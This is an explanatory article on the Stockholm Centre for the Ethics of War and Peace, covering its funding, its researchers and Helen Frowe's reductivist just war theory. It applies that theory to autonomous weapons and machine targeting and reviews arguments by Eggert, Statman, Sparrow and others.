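# The Stockholm Centre for the Ethics of War and Peace and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons

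## The Centre's aims, researchers and funding

The Stockholm Centre for the Ethics of War and Peace is a small research centre in the Department of Philosophy at Stockholm University. It opened in May 2014. The philosopher Helen Frowe directs it, and most of its money comes from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private Swedish funder of research. The Centre studies just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when people may go to war, how they may fight and what they owe one another afterwards.

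An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classes as an enemy vehicle. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person still picks the target and fires. Such weapons raise questions for just war theory, but the Centre has mostly worked on other topics. Its job advertisements between 2016 and 2025 and the notices for its two workshops in spring 2026 list no programme on autonomous weapons or military AI. Its links with the subject are less direct. Frowe defends reductivism, the view that the moral rules for killing are the same in war as outside it, which has consequences for what a machine may target. A textbook and a handbook of hers contain chapters on remote weapons. Isaac Taylor, a philosopher whom Stockholm University lists as a member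 of the department but not of the Centre, studies how AI might undermine responsibility.

The Centre is separate from the similarly named Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has a Governance of AI Programme. Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher at SIPRI, contributed to a report on military AI from a project at the University of Southern Denmark. SIPRI announced a two-day course for May 2026 in The Hague on the law and governance of military AI, including autonomous weapons.

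### Founding and grants

The Centre began with a Wallenberg Academy Fellowship, which gave Frowe SEK 7.5 million over five years to move her research from the University of Kent to Stockholm. Stockholm University reported in spring 2014 that she had received it just over a year earlier, so around the start of 2013. Frowe told the university's reporter that no British university could make such an offer. At the time, her office was almost empty, she planned to do most of her research in Britain, and the first postdoctoral researcher was still months away. In *She is starting Sweden's first research center for war ethics*, the Foundation presented the Centre as the first of its kind in the country.

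Frowe wanted to revise just war theory, a tradition that goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. In its usual form, the theory treats war as something states do, and as a special condition with its own morality. Soldiers act as parts of a collective, so nobody puts them on trial for killing in war, even if their side had no right to fight. Frowe doubted this. She told the Foundation that if it is wrong for me to kill you, it is hard to see how I could make it right by joining a group that wants you dead. Terrorism had also strained the traditional view, because it was unclear whether members of a terrorist group counted as soldiers or as ordinary criminals. Stockholm University similarly says the Centre's remit is to improve the state-based theory in light of recent wars and terrorism, and to study what comes after a war, such as amnesties, war crimes trials and the duties of the victors.

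The three-day opening began on 23 May 2014, when Jeff McMahan, then at Rutgers University, gave the first Wallenberg Public Lecture on the Ethics of War and Peace. The two-day conference that followed, *The Ethics of War in the 21st Century*, covered how just war theory had changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The invited speakers included Frances Kamm of Harvard and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, and a separate panel discussed international law.

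The Foundation later extended the fellowship by five years for a project on foreign intervention. Stockholm University's notice gives the sum, SEK 8.75 million, only in its web address. The notice is undated, but the extension probably began around 2018, when the first five years would have ended. In a *Call for Applications* that year, the Centre offered a doctoral place with some preference for work on intervention. The project dealt with a conflict between the duty to save people and the permission we each seem to have to give extra weight to our own lives and plans. A state faces this conflict on a large scale when it could stop a massacre abroad only by losing its own soldiers. Arming and training rebels can seem to avoid the conflict, since it helps the victims while the state's own troops stay at home. Frowe had once more or less favoured intervention to protect civilians, but she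 became sceptical. "War is an inefficient way of saving lives," she told the Foundation in *Heading a Swedish center for research on the ethics of war*. She argued that states that really want to save lives would do better to pay for medicine and health care in poor countries.

By then the Centre was funded by a different award, a Wallenberg Scholar grant. It paid for a core team of three or four researchers and for workshops with philosophers, political scientists and lawyers from abroad. The Foundation's article does not include the amount. The article dates from 2020 or early 2021, since it refers to a 2020 paper and Stockholm University last updated its notice of the article in March 2021. That notice lists Frowe as both Academy Fellow and Scholar, so the two awards may have overlapped.

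Alongside the Swedish funding, the UK Arts and Humanities Research Council paid for a project on cultural heritage in war from 2017 to 2020. Frowe led it with Derek Matravers of the Open University. The project was prompted by the jihadist group ISIS's destruction of sites such as the Temple of Bel in Palmyra. Frowe and Matravers asked when an army may damage such places and how much anyone should risk to protect them. They came to think protection much harder to justify than most people suppose, because the value of a monument must be weighed against the danger to human lives. In its 2018 *Call for Applications* for a researcher, the Centre named the US Military Academy at West Point and the Norwegian Ethics Council for the Defence Sector as partners on the project.

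The latest grant is the largest of those with a published sum. In 2024 the Foundation again named Frowe a Wallenberg Scholar, with about $1.7 million over five years for a project on the ethics of deterrence, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Frowe Wins $1.7M Grant on Ethics of Deterrence*. Deterring people means discouraging them from acting by making the consequences worse or the risks greater. Philosophers have written a good deal about deterrent punishment and nuclear deterrence, and Frowe wants a general account that would also cover defensive alliances, immigration policy and war.

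Frowe's central worry is that deterrence can push harm onto bystanders. In the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Exploring the ethics of deterrence*, she gives the example of a security camera, which protects one house but may send the burglar next door. Alliances may work the same way. Each NATO member threatens to respond to an attack on any other, which makes members safer but may make a country outside the alliance a more attractive target. This commitment may also make that country harder to help. NATO states said they could not join Ukraine's defence directly because the war would escalate dramatically if Russia shot down one of their aircraft. Frowe concludes that alliances are less obviously permissible than governments assume, not that they are wrong.

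Frowe's provisional view of war as a deterrent is stricter. She thinks a justification should rest mainly on the effects of harming people responsible for the threat. If the deterrent works only because a whole population suffers, it is much less likely to be justified. Nobody can observe what the enemy would have done otherwise, and Frowe allows that this uncertainty may sometimes rule out deterrence altogether.

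None of these grants has autonomous weapons as its stated purpose. The Wallenberg awards go to Frowe personally, and the Centre's agenda has followed her interests from intervention to rescue to deterrence, so a programme on military AI would probably have needed a change in her interests or another funder interested in the subject.

### The researchers

Frowe took her PhD at the University of Reading in 2007, spending the final part of it working with McMahan at Rutgers. She then held posts at Sheffield and Kent. She is professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm, a field that in Sweden covers ethics, political philosophy and related subjects. Her main book on killing is *Defensive Killing* (2014). She also wrote the textbook *The Ethics of War and Peace*, which reached its third edition in 2022, and edited two collections, *How We Fight* (2014) with Gerald Lang and *The Oxford Handbook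 of Ethics of War* (2017) with Lazar. The heritage project led to *Stones and Lives*, which she wrote with Matravers. According to her Stockholm University staff profile, one of her papers on the duty to rescue won the 2019 Marc Sanders Prize in Political Philosophy.

Most of the others have stayed a few years and brought their own research subjects. Stockholm University's *People*, an old, undated staff list, includes two people besides Frowe. Lisa Hecht worked on self-defence and rights, and Benjamin Matheson worked on ethics, metaphysics, moral psychology and the philosophy of religion. According to Hecht's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020), she wrote a doctoral thesis, *Victims of War* (2019), and then won SEK 3.15 million from the Swedish Research Council for three years of postdoctoral work. She has been an assistant professor at the University of Bern since February 2026.

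William Bülow was a postdoctoral researcher on the heritage project. Attila Mráz, whom PhilPeople lists as a researcher at the Centre, works on democratic theory and the right to vote. Romy Eskens edited the Centre's blog. She completed her PhD at Stockholm in 2022 with a thesis on attitudes, partiality and rescue, and joined Utrecht University in January 2023.

Joseph Bowen joined the Centre as a postdoctoral researcher after finishing a PhD in 2020, worked on rights, rescue and the justification of harm, and is now a lecturer at Leeds. Bowen is the only former member with a listed publication on AI. Stockholm University's profile *Joseph Bowen*, which dates from Bowen's time there, lists a 2020 chapter with John Basl, "AI as a Moral Right-Holder". Judging by its title, the chapter concerns what people might owe to AI systems rather than weapons.

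Public sources for 2026 link two people to the Centre, Frowe and Jonas Haeg. Haeg completed a PhD at King's College London in 2023 and, according to the college, works on self-defence, compensation and punishment, and how these bear on war and policing. In October 2025 Uppsala University listed Haeg as a member of the Centre when announcing a seminar, later cancelled, on why states have a strong reason not to punish offenders whom injustice has pushed towards crime. Haeg was also the contact for the Centre's *Workshop on Deterrence and Deontology* in March 2026. Neither Frowe nor Haeg names AI as a research interest in these profiles.

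Stockholm University gave Haeg's affiliation as "King's College London/Stockholm" in November 2022, before the Centre advertised a two-year postdoctoral post in October 2024. Haeg may have got that post, since the new fellow was to organise workshops and edit the blog, and Haeg has done both, but the earlier connection could also explain this work. The Foundation reported that Frowe also meant to recruit a doctoral student to work on deterrence and related issues. The Centre advertised a doctoral place in December 2024 and again, with wider eligibility, in February 2025. Whoever got it does not appear in the Centre's event notices of 2026, but these may be incomplete, because the Centre has its own website for its staff, events and research, to which Stockholm University directs visitors. The Centre was still active in 2026, when Stockholm University counted it among the department's strengths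 in an advertisement for a doctoral student.

### Research topics, and AI elsewhere

The Centre's job advertisements show roughly what it has wanted to study. A 2016 *Call for Applications* listed "war and technology" among many possible topics for a postdoctoral researcher, as did a 2018 call for doctoral students. By 2020 the Centre was looking for work on the duty to rescue, with refugees, climate change and immigration as examples.

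The advertisement of October 2024, *Two Year Postdoctoral Fellow*, lists fifteen topics that the Centre's research had already covered. Some concern war directly: humanitarian intervention, accountability for war crimes, heritage, and compensation after war. Most are general moral and political philosophy, including self-defence, rescue, rights, risk, consent, partiality, moral responsibility and legitimate authority. The remaining three are democratic theory and citizens' responsibilities, refugees and immigration, and commemoration. The list does not include autonomous weapons, AI or technology in general. The doctoral advertisement of February 2025, *PhD Student in Practical Philosophy*, repeats the list and adds a particular interest in deterrence.

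These lists are not quite comparable, because the Centre was inviting proposals in 2016 and 2018 and describing past work in 2024. They suggest that it was open to research on military technology, but that nobody did enough of it for the Centre to count it as one of its subjects. The Centre's events in 2026 fit this. None of the eight talks on the programme of the March workshop has AI in its title, and Frowe's was on collective defence agreements. For its online Early Career Workshop in May, the Centre invited papers on anything connected to the ethics of war and peace. Its examples of topics included moral responsibility and punishment, but none concerned technology.

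The Centre also publishes a blog for general readers, which started in June 2015 as the Ethical War Blog with five articles. According to *New ethics and war blog* (2015), these included one by James Pattison on whether arming rebels in places like Syria is better than intervening, and one by Adil Ahmad Haque on ISIS and the destruction of culture. The blog is now called Public Ethics and covers a wider range of topics. The Public Ethics Blog's Bluesky account lists Haeg as editor and announced posts in 2025 on birthright citizenship, assisted dying and the right of conquest in Ukraine and Gaza. Two of that year's posts dealt with technology, one on content moderation at Meta and one on Australia's social media ban for under-16s. None of the announced posts was about autonomous weapons.

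The Wallenberg Foundations do fund research on AI in war, but through a separate national programme, WASP-HS. They launched it in 2019 to support research on how AI and autonomous systems affect people and society. In 2026 WASP-HS gave a research network, AI-WAR, SEK 1.5 million over three years, starting in July (*New research network to explore AI and warfare*, 2026). Antoine Bousquet, a political scientist, and Matthew Ford, of the Department of War Studies, lead the network from the Swedish Defence University. The university's page *AI-WAR* lists "autonomous weapons systems and human control" among the network's research areas, along with military decision-making and the ethics and law of military AI.

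AI-WAR will receive only as much over three years as Frowe's first fellowship brought in each year, and the network's money is for seminars, workshops and small grants rather than a permanent team. WASP-HS is also paying for two doctoral students in war studies at the same university. Both are due to start in the autumn of 2026 and will work on AI and war, with Bousquet as their main supervisor.

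## The Centre's theory of who may be killed, applied to machine targeting

Frowe's theory of killing is about people, not machines. When Daniel Rhodes asked her in an interview about the next frontiers for just war theory, she said that others were studying whether military AI raises new moral questions or new versions of old ones, and then turned to her own work on rescue. Her theory still bears on machine targeting, because someone has to define a legitimate target before a machine can search for one, and Frowe's definition is very different from the law's.

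### Traditionalism and reductivism

Traditionalism is the view that killing in war falls under special moral rules, so that soldiers on both sides may kill each other. Michael Walzer is its best-known modern defender. *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (Lazar 2017) sets out three principles that Walzer shares with the laws of war. They are that combatants must target only combatants, that any unintended harm to noncombatants must be proportionate to the military objective, and that combatants who follow these rules fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for.

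Frowe's case against the last of these principles goes roughly like this:

1. The same moral principles govern all harming without consent, in war or anywhere else. Frowe put it this way in an interview with Marshall, *Understanding Defensive Killing*: force must be necessary for, and proportionate to, a just cause, and there are no special principles for soldiers, police officers or rioters.
2. Acting for a group or for political reasons does not create a permission to kill.
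3. People keep their right not to be killed unless they do something to forfeit it, and defending people against an unjust attack does not forfeit it.
4. So soldiers who fight justly for a just cause keep that right, and their enemies have no legitimate targets at all.

An aggressor's soldiers therefore cannot fight permissibly, even if they never harm a civilian. Frowe compares them to a thief. No amount of force is proportionate to wrongly stealing a wallet, and needing to stab the owner to get it does not justify the stabbing. She told Rhodes that killing soldiers who fight for a just cause is "at least as bad as attacks on civilians", although the law forbids only the latter.

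Traditionalists usually reject the first step, since they think war has its own morality. Another way to resist the argument is to say that soldiers have consented to being attacked. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins model volunteers on both sides as agreeing to rules that let each side's soldiers attack the other's. If that were right, Frowe's principles for harming without consent would not settle who may be killed. But the model fits conscripts badly, and the paper defers the argument about them. A reductivist could also ask why people defending their homes would agree to let the invaders kill them.

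Someone convinced by Frowe might still want to keep the same legal rules for both sides, and Eggert (2022) gives several reasons in *Handle With Care*. It is often hard to be certain which cause is just, and soldiers can rarely tell which people in front of them have kept their rights. Some soldiers fight under duress or believe lies about the war, like the Russian soldiers who thought they were freeing Ukrainians from fascists. It would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives. Some people also fear that making soldiers answer for the justice of their war would destabilise a fragile system.

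Frowe (2018), in *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*, describes a related complaint from the philosopher Henry Shue that reductivists have nothing to tell soldiers on the unjust side except not to fight. This seems a serious limitation for anyone writing rules of war, which have to restrain those soldiers too.

### Liability, distinction, necessity and proportionality

On the account that Frowe calls widely accepted, a person is liable to be harmed if they bear sufficient moral responsibility for an unjustified threat and harming them is a necessary and proportionate means of averting it. A liable person has forfeited their usual right against that harm, so it does not wrong them. Someone whose death would avert no such threat is not liable to be killed, however bad their character or past. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility is sufficient.

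The principle of distinction, set out in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Wood (2025) explains in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the rule also protects enemy soldiers who are surrendering, in captivity, or too badly hurt to defend themselves. Frowe agrees that attackers must aim only at legitimate targets, but she denies that the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate targets is the same as the one between combatants and everyone else.

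Force is necessary when no less harmful means would achieve the same end. In law, that end can be any legitimate military purpose, and attackers must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. For Frowe, the end must also be morally good, so the thief's stabbing fails the test.

The law and Frowe's theory also differ on proportionality. The law prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and either side can gain such an advantage. Frowe weighs harms only against morally significant goods, such as stopping violations of people's rights. On her view, soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no such goods to weigh against the harm they cause.

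Rhodes asked Frowe about President Trump's decision to call off a strike on Iran because 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the shooting down of an unmanned drone. Frowe replied that retaliation is never permissible, since force has to achieve something. If the aim was to deter Iran from shooting down more drones, nobody could say whether 150 deaths would be proportionate without knowing what those drones were going to do and what harm they might prevent. She also thinks the law leaves proportionality and military necessity so vague that they are open to abuse and hard to enforce.

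### When civilians can be liable

In *Defensive Killing*, Frowe applies the same standard to civilians. Oxford University Press summarises her as arguing that noncombatants who intentionally contribute to an unjust war forfeit their rights and are liable to attack by combatants fighting a just one. Her examples in the interview with Marshall include making munitions, providing intelligence and providing medical supplies. According to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, she has argued that even saving the lives of wounded soldiers can count as contributing, and the reasoning could extend to the Red Cross. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre think a contribution must be significant to make someone liable, but Frowe has argued that liability depends on whether people contribute, not on how much.

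Frowe expects permissible attacks on civilians to be "few and far between", because it is hard to kill a munitions worker without endangering innocent people nearby, and killing a typical contributor would not do enough good to justify those further harms. Most civilians therefore remain protected in practice, but much of their protection comes from proportionality rather than from their civilian status.

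Many readers find that too weak a basis for liability. In *Defending Civilians from Defensive Killing* (2018), Adil Ahmad Haque, one of the first contributors to the Centre's blog, calls the book excellent in many respects but deeply unsettling. *The 'Unjust War' Trap* (Oxford Political Review, 2023) includes a harsher reading, in which people who vote for a warlike government are as liable as the head of state who launches the war. Frowe's examples in the interview are closer to the fighting than voting is, but if the size of a contribution does not matter, it is hard to see exactly which contributors she would exclude.

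The main objection is Seth Lazar's Responsibility Dilemma, which Frowe sets out in her introduction to the symposium. If a little responsibility for an unjust threat is enough to make someone liable, then many soldiers are liable, but so are many civilians who knowingly contribute to the war in small ways. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, then most civilians are not liable, but neither are many soldiers on the unjust side, who were under duress or believed convincing lies. Any war would then involve deliberately killing many people who are not liable, which makes pacifism difficult to avoid.

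Lazar leans towards the demanding standard. He argues that if war is ever justified, it must be because killing many innocent soldiers can be the lesser evil. He adds that killing civilians is still worse than killing soldiers, partly because a civilian is more likely to be innocent. Frowe, by contrast, names herself and Victor Tadros as philosophers who explicitly deny that killing civilians is generally worse. But Lazar may not have escaped his own dilemma. Yitzhak Benbaji objects that killing innocent soldiers could be bad enough to rule out war even if killing civilians is worse still. Anyone who bases the permission to kill on individual responsibility, not just Frowe, therefore seems to face the problem.

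### A hypothetical example: 100 people flagged as fighters

A hypothetical targeting system flags 100 people as enemy fighters, of whom 90 are fighters and ten are civilians. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Decide Who Is a Target*, the Israeli military is said to use a system of roughly this kind, called Lavender, to score people by how likely they are to be militants. Lavender is a decision-support system, which informs people's choices about whom to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon would go on to strike by itself.

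Under the rule of distinction, the 90 are lawful targets unless they are surrendering, captured or incapacitated, or belong to a protected group such as medics. Their reasons for fighting make no difference. The ten are civilians, and nobody may deliberately attack them, but killing them by mistake is not automatically unlawful. Wood points out that commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The questions are whether they did everything feasible to check the targets, whether they expected civilians to be there, whether another weapon would have spared more of them, and whether the expected harm was excessive. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. None of these rules contains a percentage, so being right 90 times out of 100 has no fixed legal meaning.

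The average may not be much use if, as Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the duty to verify applies to the actual person selected for attack rather than to the category. An operator who launches a weapon to search for "enemy fighters" does not yet know whom it will select, so Sari concludes that the operator cannot fully meet the duty at that point. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the stricter position that operators must complete all verification before launch.

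It also matters how the ten got onto the list. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) finds that false positives can arise at different stages. For example, the military may have defined "fighter" too broadly and included an armed group's clerks. The software may have misread an innocent pattern of phone calls. Or it may have correctly identified a fighter whose brother now carries his phone. More accurate software would not fix a bad definition. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could gradually decline if states come to treat probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment. Wood is more optimistic, at least about wars between uniformed armies, because machines can already recognise uniforms and standard gestures of surrender.

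A reductivist needs further facts. The following is an inference from the principles above, which Frowe has not endorsed. Suppose the attackers' cause is just and the 90 fighters are on the unjust side. Thirty are conscripts who believe they are repelling an invasion, and the other 60 volunteered knowing that their war was wrong. Three of the ten civilians knowingly make ammunition for the war.

If a little responsibility is enough for liability, 93 people may be liable, the 90 fighters and the three ammunition workers. If liability requires full culpability and a direct threat, at most 60 are liable. Even if all 93 were liable, that alone would not justify striking everyone on the list. The attack would still have to be necessary, and the deaths of the other seven civilians would have to be proportionate to the good it achieved.

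Suppose instead that the attackers are the aggressors, and the people on the list are justly defending their country or helping to defend it. On Frowe's view, nobody on the list is liable to be killed. Better software would exclude the ten civilians but still select 90 people whom the attackers have no right to kill. Two opposing armies could use the same system equally lawfully, but one of them would commit a grave wrong with every accurate strike.

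A classifier's estimate of whether someone is a fighter doesn't help determine whether the war is just or whether that person is responsible. Whether the war is just is a question for the people who start and fight it, but individual responsibility varies from one target to the next. Surveillance might reveal who works in an ammunition factory, but it is much harder to see how it would reveal that someone acted under duress or made a sincere mistake.

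A human soldier is not obviously better placed to judge liability. A rifleman looking across a field can see a uniform and a weapon, but not whether the person was forced to enlist. Wood notes that infantry clearing a trench can often tell that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a pilot usually cannot. But getting closer rarely helps with liability, and Eggert thinks that soldiers often find it practically impossible to judge who has kept their rights. Soldiers do have the advantage that they can think about their own side's cause and refuse to fight. That affects whether they attack at all, but does little to help them tell conscripts from volunteers. So if a machine made fewer mistakes about civilians, a reductivist on the just side would have some reason to prefer it.

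In *Risky Killing*, Lazar responds to this uncertainty by arguing that the wrongness of a killing depends partly on the probability that the victim is not liable. In the example with a just cause, a randomly chosen person on the list has a 7% chance of not being liable under the low standard and at least a 40% chance under the high one, though the system's error rate is 10% in both cases. Benbaji objects that this approach would stop soldiers from firing whenever they could not tell fighters from civilians, which would make armed groups that hide among civilians very hard to fight.

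### Published arguments about autonomous weapons

The recent articles by Wood, Wolf and Sari are about the law, so the closest published application of reductivist ideas to autonomous weapons is still Eggert's 2022 paper. Eggert rejects the common assumption that these weapons would be acceptable if they could follow the laws of war. Eggert argues that even perfect compliance is compatible with wrongful killing on a massive scale, because the law allows soldiers to kill people who have done nothing to lose their rights. There are good reasons to tolerate this in human soldiers, who face duress and confusion. Robots face neither, so Eggert sees no reason to give them the same permission.

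Eggert suggests that autonomous weapons might therefore need a stricter law that allows them to harm only people who are "overwhelmingly likely" to be liable. The paper gives no figure, so it is unclear whether 93 out of 100 would be enough. Eggert also concedes that separate laws for different weapons look unworkable and that individual liability is notoriously hard to determine. The fallback options are to let autonomous weapons attack only property or use only non-lethal force. Keeping a human in control would not solve the problem, although it might help to avoid a responsibility gap, in which nobody can properly be held responsible for what a machine did.

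The argument works better for some of the reasons behind equal legal rules than for others. One reason is that it would be unfair to forbid a frightened conscript to shoot back, and a robot has no comparable claim. Another is that soldiers can be honestly mistaken about their cause, but the people who launch these weapons can be just as mistaken. Eggert answers that a justification for letting humans kill does not automatically extend to machines. That is true, but it does not explain why the honest mistakes of the person who launched the machine should no longer count.

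Traditionalism can lead to an objection too. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers give up their right not to be targeted only to agents who can understand the value of human life. Machines cannot, so a commander who sends one to kill enemy soldiers breaks the agreement between the two sides and disrespects the people it targets. On this view it would be wrong to let an autonomous weapon kill even the 90 fighters, however accurate it was and whichever side was in the right. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people find killer robots grotesque, and they leave open whether the objection outweighs the lives that such weapons might save. A reductivist who rejects the agreement cannot use this argument. Even for traditionalists, the argument depends on the terms of an unwritten contract, which someone else could equally interpret as allowing any lawful weapon.

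## Drones and autonomous weapons in the Centre's books and events

Frowe's textbook has a chapter on remote warfare, and a handbook she co-edited has one on drones and robots. The handbook chapter, whose author works outside the Centre, contains the most detailed arguments about these weapons in any work connected to the Centre. The Centre's events have rarely addressed the subject.

### The textbook and the handbook

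"Remote Warfare" is the eleventh of twelve chapters in the 2022 edition of Frowe's *The Ethics of War and Peace*. It follows a chapter on terrorists and torture and precedes one on what follows a war. The chapter's title refers to distance rather than autonomy. Routledge, the publisher, lists "weapons and technology" among the book's key topics but does not mention autonomous weapons or AI.

The chapter was already in Frowe's second edition, published in 2015, when most of the public argument was about remotely piloted drones. Routledge advertised that edition as having new material on weapons and technology, and the third as having additions on other subjects, such as duties to refugees, indirect intervention and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Frowe revised the whole book for the third edition, so she may have changed this chapter too.

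Lazar and Frowe edited *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of War*. Of its 28 chapters, only "Drones and Robots", by the University of Haifa philosopher Daniel Statman, has a weapon in its title. Frowe edited the chapter, but handbook editors often publish people they disagree with. Her own chapter is on the just war framework in general.

### Statman's case for drones and robots

Statman claims in *Drones and Robots* (2018) that the arguments against "killer robots" are "pretty weak" and that drone campaigns seem much more humane than the great battles of the past. He also claims that these weapons allow a better fit between people's moral responsibility and their vulnerability to defensive force.

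Statman (2014) defended much of this in an earlier essay, *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*. He wrote mainly about drones, but held that the same points apply, with adjustments, to other unmanned weapons. He argues that without drones, a state fighting Al-Qaeda would not negotiate but would use tanks, helicopters and other less precise weapons, which would almost certainly kill more civilians. If lethal force is wrong in such a conflict, then using tanks is wrong too. Drones also protect a state's own soldiers and cost less than manned aircraft, and a few strikes might persuade an aggressor to back down before a full-scale war.

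Statman then sets a test for objections to drones, which he calls the Non-Pacifist Assumption. A good objection must not also condemn conventional weapons that everyone accepts, because that would lead to something close to pacifism. He thinks most objections fail this test. Some people find it disrespectful to kill a man who is out walking and cannot see the drone, perhaps because soldiers who meet face to face recognise each other as human. But a helicopter pilot doesn't see her victims' faces either. Others say drones are unfair because the man has no chance. But soldiers have no chance against an F-16 either, and people once made similar complaints about crossbows and submarines.

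Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, makes a more sophisticated objection. He thinks most soldiers are young, indoctrinated and under pressure, and so no guiltier than civilians. In his view, they are permitted to kill each other only because each is defending himself against the other, so a side that runs no risk loses that permission. Statman replies that artillery crews far from their targets also run almost no risk, and that Kahn's view would rule out nearly all humanitarian intervention.

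Reductivists can give a more direct answer. If the permission to kill depends on the target's liability, as Frowe believes, it does not matter whether the attacker is in danger. Jeff McMahan, the Centre's first Wallenberg lecturer, discusses Kahn in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, along with Walzer's view that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. McMahan points out that if Walzer means only the risks needed to avoid harming bystanders, his view is no objection to remote weapons, because a soldier who can be just as careful from a distance has no reason to go closer.

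Statman's test is less useful for autonomous weapons than for drones. A drone pilot chooses a target much as a helicopter pilot does, so anyone who accepts helicopters needs a reason to reject drones. The closest familiar equivalent to a weapon that selects its own victims may be a landmine, which many people object to.

His claim that drone campaigns are more humane also depends on what they are compared with. By the standard of his own essay, he should compare them with what states would otherwise have done, not with the great battles of the past. If drones lead a government to attack where it would have done nothing, those deaths are additional. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that robotic weapons make war more likely, because governments can use force without their own troops being killed. Statman partly agrees that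 they have this effect, but lists it as an advantage, because states would be readier to stop a genocide. Frowe's scepticism about intervention is a reason to give this advantage less weight.

Another worry is that machines make killing too easy to organise. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons, traces this worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, who it says both feared that replacing people with technology would lead to more violence. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, writes that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have sped up the introduction of military AI, and that reports of autonomous weapons in the field are multiplying. She also describes "breathtaking levels of human and material destruction" in both wars. This doesn't show that the new weapons made the wars bloodier, since the armies might otherwise have fired more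 shells. But it does count against the hope that precise machines would replace mass destruction, because so far they have been used alongside it.

Statman's third claim is the closest to Frowe's theory. Presumably the idea is that a drone can kill the commander who planned an unjust attack, while a traditional battle mostly kills conscripts who had little say in it. This advantage is greatest when a pilot strikes a particular person whom analysts have studied. An autonomous weapon that searches for anyone who looks like a fighter would lose much of it.

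Remote weapons can also make the fit worse, depending largely on which side has them. If the aggressor has the drones, its pilots share responsibility for an unjust attack but may be thousands of kilometres from their victims. The victims may be able to shoot down the drones, but not to reach the people who sent them.

### Sparrow's argument from respect

Sparrow wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but he accepts more of the case for them than many critics do. He thinks machines could identify targets reliably in a few settings, such as fighting submarines or aircraft, where there are few civilians and military equipment is distinctive, so autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. Even in these settings, a machine might not recognise that a warship is so badly damaged that its whole crew is working just to keep it afloat. In 2016, Sparrow was much more pessimistic about using them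 against insurgents in cities, which he thought would require something like human-level general intelligence, though AI has improved greatly since then.

Sparrow also disputes the standard by which people judge these weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine only has to do better than human soldiers, and Statman's comparison with tanks and helicopters is similar. Sparrow objects that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse this by saying that others kill three. He suggests that the standard is perfection where innocent lives are at stake, and that we can reasonably expect it of soldiers even though they seldom achieve it.

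He is also not persuaded by reports that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. People who must choose between two threats to their lives may sensibly prefer the smaller one without freely consenting to it.

The point about consent seems right, but the one about perfection is less convincing as advice to a commander. She knows that an imperfect machine will sometimes kill civilians, and that some of her soldiers will too. If the attack is justified and the machine would kill fewer people, it is hard to see why she should send the soldiers.

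Sparrow's main argument would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. He takes it from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, we must do to them as persons, with an attitude they could recognise. Sparrow sees the rule of distinction as part of this requirement. An attacker who asks whether someone is a civilian, and so has a right not to be attacked, is acknowledging that person's humanity. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody asks this question, and in a sense nobody even decides that this person should die. Sparrow finds that profoundly disrespectful. His conclusion resembles that of Skerker and colleagues, but he doesn't need to assume an agreement between the two sides' soldiers.

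He then finds a serious problem with the argument himself, essentially the same as Statman's objection. The argument treats the robot as the killer, but if the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and what matters is the relationship between that officer and the victims. The officer may not know who the victims are, but neither does someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

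Sparrow's partial answer is that the more supporters praise a weapon for making complex decisions by itself, the odder it is for them to call it a mere tool. His separate argument about responsibility also applies here. But he concedes that at least some weapons then in development would probably have no agency at all, and the strongest version of the argument fails for those weapons.

The remaining argument is that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill people. He interprets this as a widespread feeling that sending a robot to kill human beings treats them "like vermin".

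Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a victim dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from a robot, a piloted drone or a manned helicopter. Statman similarly asks why killing with a robot is more disrespectful than killing with a tank. Sparrow answers that if the robot is an officer's means of killing, the weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile. The officer has launched something that will choose the victims, and people may reasonably see that as a different act.

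This version can pass Statman's test, because conventions do not have to be consistent. A society can regard one way of killing as degrading and accept another that is nearly the same. But Sparrow admits that the case is "(much) weaker than critics of these systems might prefer", although he thinks it is enough to support a treaty. The survey evidence is also open to other readings, since people might oppose killer robots because they expect them to malfunction.

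Conventions can also change. Statman's examples of crossbows and submarines suggest that people get used to new weapons. Sparrow cites chemical weapons and cluster munitions, where campaigns led to prohibitions. Either pair of examples could prove the better guide, but if armies are already using autonomous weapons, as Schwarz reports, a campaign that relies on public revulsion may have little time to succeed.

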